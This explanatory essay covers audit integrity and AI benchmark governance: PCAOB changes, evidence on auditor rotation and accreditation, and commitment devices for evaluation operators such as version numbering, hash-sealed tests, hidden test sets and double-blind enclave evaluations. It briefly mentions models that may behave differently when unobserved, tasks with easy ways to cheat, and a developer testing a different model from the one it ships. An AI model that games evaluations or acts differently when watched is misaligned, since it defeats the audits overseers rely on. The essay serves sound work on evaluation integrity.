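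The PCAOB has survived an attempt to abolish it, but its new leaders are changing how it works. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have transferred its duties to the SEC. The Senate dropped the provision after its parliamentarian ruled that it didn't belong in a budget bill. That July, the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, left at the request of the SEC's new chairman.

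Her successor, Demetrios Logothetis, set out plans in June 2026 to overhaul the inspections and revise a new standard for audit firms' quality controls (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). That month the board proposed to scrap several quality control rules adopted in 2024, including one that would have made the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

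In July the PCAOB named the 12 members of a new Inspections Modernization Council (Bramwell, 2026, *Here's Who's Serving on the PCAOB's Inspections Modernization Council*). By late August it was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). Audits are meant to protect investors, and closing the office removes one of their routes into the organization. But the PCAOB has also become more open in one respect. In October it updated its agendas for new standards, research and rules after inviting public comments on them for the first time (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*).

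*PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the six largest audit firms got better results in the inspection reports released in August. These could come from better audits, more lenient inspections, or a different choice of files, and a reader can't tell which from the number of deficiencies alone. If an AI regulator published the same kind of statistics, it would help to have a second team reinspect a few files each year using the previous year's criteria.

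### Changing the auditor every few years

Compulsory rotation limits how long a company can keep the same auditor. It should make auditors more independent, since they will lose the client eventually whatever they report, and a successor may find what they missed. But a new auditor knows less about the company, and an outgoing one may want to be hired by other companies that prefer leniency.

Before the experiment, Gujarat already had a rotation rule that barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, yet false reports were common. Plants still chose the next auditor, so every firm had a reason to be known as lenient.

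Evidence from company accounts is also discouraging. Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since 1975. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, found that new auditors there spent more hours on the work, and that audited earnings were of lower quality in an auditor's first three years than later. The EU has since required most listed companies to change firms after ten years, with extensions in some cases. The United States requires the lead audit partner, but not the firm, to rotate every five years. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen testified in favor of rotating firms when Congress was writing Sarbanes-Oxley, but Congress didn't require it.

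Rotating individuals may work better than rotating firms. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined almost 17,000 inspections of working conditions at factories that supply big brands. Inspection teams reported fewer violations when a member had visited the factory before, or when the factory paid for the inspection. Familiarity may have made inspectors more lenient, although some factories had probably fixed problems found on the earlier visit.

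South Korea has combined rotation with government assignment. Under a system that began in 2020, many listed companies choose their own auditor for six years, and then the regulator appoints one for the next three. The country had already appointed auditors for companies at high risk of manipulating their accounts. *Does auditor designation by the regulatory authority improve audit quality?* (Kim and Yi, 2009) found that these companies manipulated their earnings less than companies that chose their own auditors. The two groups differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment, but it suggests that the gains from assigning auditors aren't limited to pollution audits.

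### What accreditation adds

Accreditation means a recognized body checks whether an auditor is competent. In Gujarat, the regulator recertified every audit team every two years, and team members needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering. These requirements didn't stop the false reports, because most auditors knew how to measure pollution but had little reason to do it honestly. TÜV Rheinland also had official authorization throughout the years it certified PIP.

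Training seems to matter. Short and colleagues found that teams with less experience and training reported fewer violations, presumably because they missed more. Accreditation could therefore help where auditors lack skill, but it does little when an auditor knows the right answer and prefers not to report it.

It may also drive out weak firms if it is backed by real inspections. After Sarbanes-Oxley, more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing public companies. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, found that the firms that left tended to do poorer work than those that stayed. Clients could easily find replacements because there were hundreds of small auditors to choose from. AI developers have far fewer options, and losing even two competent auditors might leave some developers with nobody to hire.

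*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared privately accredited hospitals with those that state agencies reviewed instead, covering more than 4 million patients at 4,400 hospitals. Death rates after surgery were 2.4% in both groups. Accredited hospitals readmitted slightly fewer patients with medical conditions, but there was little sign that accreditation made patients much safer. Hospitals chose which kind of review to have, so unmeasured differences between them may have hidden a benefit.

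### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat reform worked partly because pollution is easy to measure again. A college could take another sample from the same pipe two weeks later and compare the result with a legal limit. Some claims about AI can also be rechecked. If an auditor reports that a filter blocked 98% of 1,000 dangerous requests, another team can send the same requests to the same version of the model. The developer would have to preserve that version, because an update could change the result.

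Many safety questions have no fixed limit or standard test. Whether a company's leaders take warnings seriously is largely a matter of judgment, and so is whether a model would behave differently if it thought nobody was watching. Auditors can also disagree honestly about whether a model has a serious flaw. If any competent team has a 60% chance of finding a given flaw, there is a 24% chance that the auditor misses it and the back-checker finds it. A regulator that treated every such disagreement as dishonesty would punish many honest auditors and encourage the rest to raise false alarms. A regulator could still look for auditors that miss unusually many flaws over many audits.

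Back-checks would accumulate far more slowly in AI than in Gujarat, where one audit team could cover 15 plants and make 45 visits a year. With a 20% chance of a back-check on each visit, that team could expect nine a year. At the same rate, an AI auditor that audited two clients once a year would have a 64% chance of facing no back-checks in a given year. Back-checking every audit would avoid this problem. It would take few checks because there are only a handful of frontier developers, but each check would need scarce experts and secure access to the model.

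Random assignment is also harder with so few auditors. If only three firms were qualified, a developer could try to stay on good terms with all of them. Some might also have conflicts of interest because they already advise the developer on safety or work closely with a competitor. Random assignment would still remove the main reward for leniency, since the developer couldn't choose the firm that had treated it best. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client is expensive, as it would be at a frontier developer. Longer assignments would save money but give the auditor's staff more time to become friendly with the developer's.

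Central payment needs less adaptation. The common fund that Tech Policy Press proposed could charge each developer according to its size, much as the PCAOB charges public companies. The fund would have to pay auditors enough to do thorough work. If it paid half of what a careful audit cost, auditors might skip tests, as they had in Gujarat, even if developers had no influence over them.

Unannounced checks on the finished product could be cheaper for AI than for breast implants. An auditor can open an ordinary customer account and see whether the public model behaves like the copy the developer supplied for testing. This would catch a simple substitution, but it wouldn't show what employees could do with an unreleased model. For that, auditors would need the kind of access that the higher AI Assurance Levels require, and the developer would usually know they were there.

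Honest reports would also need consequences. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cleaned up because the regulator could shut them down. The White House accord is voluntary, and Illinois can fine a developer at most $1 million for a first violation. An AI developer might therefore read an accurate and alarming audit, pay the fine and release the model anyway, unless its customers, insurers or investors put more pressure on it than the state did.

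## What can an operator commit to in advance?

The Gujarat reform took some choices away from the plants and their auditors. An operator can also give up some of its own choices before it knows whom they would help. For example, a leaderboard can fix its scoring formula before anyone submits a model, and a prize fund can hand the money to a bank. Such a commitment does little good unless outsiders can tell when the operator breaks it.

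### Numbered versions

An operator that expects to revise its rules can number each version, keep the old ones available, and report results under both the old and new versions when it switches. This guards against unnoticed rule changes.

METR did this in January 2026 with its estimates of models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the new version added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. Some of the old tasks had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or easy ways to cheat. METR published the old and new estimates side by side.

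| Estimate | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Time for the leading models' horizon to double, since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |

A bet that GPT-5's horizon was longer than three hours would have lost under the old version and won under the new one. A forecasting platform can avoid disputes over this by naming the version in the question.

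METR had also changed the software that runs the tests. To separate the effect of the software from that of the new tasks, it ran five models through the old tasks on both the old and new software. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes and the one for OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78, but METR attributed most of the overall revision to the new tasks and to chance.

An operator can compare versions of a test only on models it can still run. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available. Correct version numbers also don't show that a revision was neutral, because an operator that favored one model could add tasks that suited it. METR acknowledged that it had no rigid criteria for selecting tasks and that the new ones probably differed slightly in difficulty.

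Corrections also need to be open to checking. In March, METR (2026) disclosed that fixing a modelling mistake had lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides the estimates from before and after the fix, along with the raw data and code, so anyone who doubts the revision can redo the calculation.

### Every score, with no retractions

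Private testing on Arena lets a developer withdraw a model before the public sees its score. An operator can rule this out by promising to publish, by a fixed date, every score it produces. Ideally it would give each test a public number before the test starts. If results then appeared for tests 1 to 40 except number 17, everyone would know that a result was missing.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, comes fairly close to this. It runs ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks that test whether an AI system can learn something new. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize does not withhold, edit or delay results at a sponsor's request. It publishes a public model's score within 30 days of finishing the test, and an unreleased model's score within 30 days of the model's release. It runs each evaluation once, so nobody can pick the best of several runs.

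The deadline for unreleased models starts only when a model is released, so a developer could test ten variants, release one, and face no deadline for the other nine. ARC Prize tells developers not to use its tests as a development tool, which should discourage testing many variants, but the policy doesn't limit the number. ARC Prize also chooses which models to test and may remove old ones from the list.

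A ban on retractions shouldn't keep a false score in place. If a developer cheats, ARC Prize may remove the result and publicly note that it was invalid. Leaving the score visible but crossed out would be safer, because readers could see the operator's change and judge the reason for it.

### Tests that contestants can't see

A contestant who has the questions can train on them, so many operators keep some hidden. ARC Prize divides its tasks into three sets: a public set that anyone can download, a "semi-private" set for testing commercial models, and a fully private set, which very few people can see, for deciding its prize competition.

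The second hidden set is there because scores reveal information even when the questions stay secret. *CapBencher*, a paper on protecting benchmarks, points out that contestants can overfit to a private test through repeated feedback. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the semi-private set for ARC-AGI-2 has 120 tasks. If contestants submit 50 programs that would each solve half of all such tasks, the luckiest will score about 60% on those 120 but would average only 50% on new ones.

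In its 2025 competition, ARC Prize therefore showed scores on the semi-private set during the contest and used the private set to pick the winners. Entrants also had to share their solutions before seeing their final scores, so a disappointed team couldn't keep its method secret.

Hidden tests can leak when the operator sends them to a model on the developer's own servers. ARC Prize requires developers to agree not to keep the data, but it accepts that some may leak anyway and releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. It also compares scores on the public and semi-private tasks, since a narrowing gap may mean the semi-private tasks have leaked. This warning sign is useful but ambiguous, because the gap also narrows when models can solve nearly all the tasks.

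### Sealing a test with a hash

If nobody else has seen a test's questions, the operator can cheat by replacing some of them after finding out who is losing. It can prevent suspicion of this with a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short string of characters called a hash. Under SHA-256, a widely used formula, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. There is no publicly known practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

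For a contest with 500 questions, the operator would take four steps:

1. It puts the questions, the answers and the scoring code into one file, and adds a long random number.
2. Before contestants submit their models, it publishes the file's hash in several places that it can't edit later.
3. It runs the contest and publishes every model's answers and score.
4. On a date set in advance, it releases the file. Anyone can compute the hash, compare it with the published one, and run the scoring code on the models' answers.

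If the operator had changed a single answer from B to C in the meantime, the hashes would not match. The random number stops contestants from guessing what is in the file. Ten questions with four options each have only 4^10, or 1,048,576, possible answer keys. If the operator hashed the answers without the random number, a contestant with a laptop could hash every possible key within seconds and find the one that matched.

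A matching hash settles some suspicions and leaves others open.

| Suspicion | Does a matching hash rule it out? |
|---|---|
| The operator swapped questions or answers after seeing results | Yes |
| The operator changed the scoring formula | Yes, if the scoring code was in the file |
| The operator gave one contestant the questions early | No |
| The questions favor one company | No, but outsiders can now read them and judge |
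| The answer key contains mistakes | No, but outsiders can now look for them |
| The operator made up a model's answers | No, someone would have to run the same model again |
| The operator prepared several tests and revealed the most convenient one | Only if it had named a single hash as the official one |

An operator with something to hide might also never release the file, so the contest rules should specify what happens if the operator misses the release date, for example that the results are void.

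*First Proof* (2026) used encryption for a similar purpose. Its organizers posted ten research-level mathematics questions along with encrypted answers, which they would release on 13 February 2026. Judging was still difficult, because a correct proof can look nothing like the organizers' own. Harvard reported that the first round had no formal grading and that some solutions were nearly impossible to check. It was also hard to tell how much help the AI systems had received from people. Nature reported that in the second round, the organizers ran the tests themselves and anonymous specialists judged the answers.

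A commitment can also lock in a mistake. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested 12 models on calculations that hospital physicists make, such as the thickness of a radiation barrier. Nusrat published hashes that fixed the test items and the grading software. After the tests, he found two points on which his barrier questions misstated the official guidance or left something open. The four best models had nine answers marked wrong between them, and four of the nine followed the guidance. Nusrat kept the original grading and reported what difference the two points made. The models lost a few marks as a result, but readers don't have to wonder whether he adjusted the answers to favor a particular model.

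The public can't check Nusrat's test questions against the hash, because he keeps them secret so that he can reuse them. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) proposes revealing only a random sample. The operator hashes each question separately and registers the hashes with several independent servers. A few seconds later, a public source of random numbers determines which questions the operator must reveal. Neither the operator nor the auditors control that source.

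If the operator reveals each question with probability p, and k questions are flawed, the chance of revealing at least one flawed question is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a tenth of the questions are revealed, the sample will almost certainly include at least one of 50 flawed questions, but it will miss a single flawed question 90% of the time. The operator could register many versions of the list and show only the one with the most favorable sample. With ten flawed questions among 1,000, one sample misses them all 35% of the time, but an operator who secretly draws five gets at least one clean sample 88% of the time. Karamuk and colleagues' defense is to agree on a name for the audit beforehand and let each server accept only one list under that name. Even then, the sample can't reveal questions that the operator left off the list.

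### Testing inside a locked chip

A hash doesn't help when the evaluator must keep its questions from the developer and the developer must keep its model from the evaluator. An enclave is a protected part of a computer chip that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how two parties can use one:

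1. One party starts an enclave, usually on a cloud company's computers.
2. The chip produces a signed hash of the software it is running. Both parties check that it matches the software they agreed on.
3. The developer uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its questions, both encrypted.
4. The test runs only after each party has approved the other's code.
5. The enclave releases the agreed results and shuts down.

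In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot in which outside evaluators tested one of its smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, without seeing the model or revealing the questions to Google (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). Some of the questions came from a reserve that no model had processed.

The pilot still required considerable trust in Google. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer don't work together against them, and Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner. Google's services signed and verified the report on what software was running. Some of Google's code for running the model was also closed to inspection, which the evaluator knew and accepted. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work for Google, disclose all of this and plan to improve it.

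Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* describes major flaws in the secure enclaves made by Nvidia, AMD and Intel.

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, but their figure comes from Nvidia, which sells the chips. Other researchers have measured it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues ran safety tests on a small Llama model in an enclave without a GPU, the type of chip that normally runs AI models (*Attestable Audits*, 2025). Wang, Waqas and Smith used the same kind of GPU as the Google pilot (*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, 2026). Asad and Grunseid tested a newer one (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026).

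| Measurement | Hardware | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | Ordinary processors | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text), against $2.61 on similar processors without protection and $0.12 on an unprotected GPU |
| Wang and colleagues | One Nvidia H100 | 15% less text per second for one model and 17.5% less for another |
| Asad and Grunseid | Up to eight Nvidia B200s | 1–3% less output when well configured, 30–40% less with standard software |

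At Wang and colleagues' higher figure, a test that normally needs $10,000 of computing would cost about $12,100, which is affordable for an audit. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which may benefit from a low estimate, but they also report the bad results from standard software.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that this technique had to become significantly more efficient before auditors could use it on frontier systems. Newer measurements weaken the objection that it is too inefficient, but each was made on a single machine, and the largest models may need many machines working together. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now cause more delay than the computing.

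A secure test could still involve a different model from the one customers use, as happened with Llama 4 on Arena. Schnabl and colleagues' design addresses this by publishing a hash of the tested model and running customers' requests in an enclave, which returns signed proof that each answer came from a model with the same hash. The developer would have to serve customers from enclaves permanently, so the extra cost would apply to its whole business rather than to one test.

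### Committing to people and money

Cryptography can't decide whether a proof is correct or make a bankrupt operator pay. For these problems, an operator has to give some of its power to other people.

| Device | What the operator fixes in advance | What it guards against | How it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recusal | Which interests bar someone from a decision, and who replaces them | Capture of individual judges | The whole organization has the conflict |
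| Appeals panel | Who sits on it, the deadline, and what happens if it misses the deadline | Mistakes and bias in the first ruling | The operator picks friendly members |
| Fallback sources | An ordered list of sources, and when to move to the next | A source that closes or changes | The sources copy one another |
| Escrow | An outside holder for the money, and the conditions for releasing it | An operator that can't pay | Nobody is left to confirm the winner |
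| Named successor | Who takes over, when, and with which data | Closure or sale | The successor is unwilling or has its own conflicts |

Under ARC Prize's recusal rule, anyone who owns shares in an AI company, advises it, or has a past or pending job there must stay out of decisions about testing that company or publishing its results. But ARC Prize also accepts donations from AI companies, and recusing individuals doesn't remove that conflict. It publishes a list of all its donors, so readers can at least take the donations into account.

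ARC Prize has a panel of three academics who review its methods and advise the board on violations, but they don't check every result. An appeals panel would need to hear individual cases. The losing party might get a week to object, and three people who had no part in the first ruling might then get three weeks to decide, with any payment held back until then. If they missed the deadline, the first ruling would stand. Binding arbitration of bounties works similarly but costs more.

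Appeals can also make rulings worse. Suppose a panel corrects 80% of the wrong rulings it hears but mistakenly overturns 5% of the right ones, and every loser appeals. If the first judge is wrong 10% of the time, appeals lower the error rate to 6.5%, but if the judge is wrong only 4% of the time, appeals raise it to 5.6%. A panel that reviews a judge who is rarely wrong should therefore overturn only clear mistakes.

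Fallback sources help most when they fail independently. If three independent sources are each wrong 5% of the time, the majority will be wrong only about 0.7% of the time. But if all three repeat a developer's own announcement, the majority will be wrong 5% of the time, the same as a single source. The operator also has to name each fallback and the exact measure to take from it. Polymarket failed to name the fallbacks in its market on the best AI model.

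For 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* guarantees $500,000 for the top scores, whether or not anyone reaches its target of 85% accuracy. This prevents disputes over whether ARC Prize owes the money. An operator could go further by putting the money in escrow with a bank or law firm, which would pay when the judges name a winner. Escrow would have helped with the Future Fund's prize only if the agreement had also named substitute judges, because the fund's team resigned before the deadline. A court might also order the money returned after a bankruptcy, as the fund's grantees feared.

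A successor needs more than a copy of the data. Papers with Code left behind an open archive, but nobody had the job of keeping it current. An operator could deposit its results and software with an archive every month, and sign an agreement that transfers its website and name to a successor if the operator stops publishing for 60 days or sells itself to a company it ranks. It couldn't put hidden test questions in an open archive, so it would need a successor it trusted to keep them secret.

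### How much should the rules decide?

Strict rules stop an operator from choosing the result, but they produce absurd results in cases that nobody foresaw. ARC Prize verifies some outside entries by comparing their scores on the public and semi-private tasks. For ARC-AGI-2, it accepts a score if the two are within 3 percentage points. There are only 120 semi-private tasks, so luck alone could easily shift the score of a system that solves half of them by 4 or 5 points, and strictly applying the limit would reject some honest entries. But letting ARC Prize waive the limit whenever an entry seemed honest would also let it favor a friend's entry.

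Some operators keep a great deal of discretion. In the rules for a 2025 contest, ARC Prize reserved the right to change the prize terms at any time to reflect "the spirit of the prize". A small nonprofit trying out a new kind of contest has good reason to want that discretion, since entrants may find a way to win that defeats the contest's purpose. But entrants still have to trust ARC Prize to decide what "the spirit of the prize" means.

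Suppose that 5% of cases involve something the rules didn't anticipate, and that applying the rules strictly gives the wrong result in all of those cases and the right result in the rest. Suppose also that an operator free to rule as it likes gets 8% of cases wrong, through bias or poor judgment, whether or not the rules anticipated them. Strict rules would then produce fewer errors than free judgment. An operator that followed the rules in foreseen cases and used its judgment only in unforeseen ones would get just 0.4% of all cases wrong (8% of 5%).

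But someone has to decide which cases are unforeseen. If the operator in the example also treated a fifth of the ordinary cases as exceptions, its errors would rise to about 1.9%. Errors at that rate would do more damage if the operator were captured, because it would find exceptions mainly when they helped its patron. The wording of the rules can't fully prevent this. In the Iran market, for example, the two sides couldn't agree on whether a deal was "permanent".

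An operator can make its discretion harder to abuse by having an outside panel declare exceptions without telling the panel who would benefit. It can also apply any new rule only from the next contest onward. If no money depends on the result, it can publish both answers, as METR did with its two versions. A prediction market can't do this because it has to pay one side.

A promise to publish can need an exception. Suppose an operator has promised to release its test of biological knowledge on 1 March, and in February a reviewer notices that 40 of the questions together explain how to make a virus more contagious. Publishing the full test would be reckless, but the operator would look as if it were hiding a rigged test if it broke its promise. If it had hashed each question separately, it could release the others and show those 40 to two inspectors named in the original rules, who would check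 them against the hashes.
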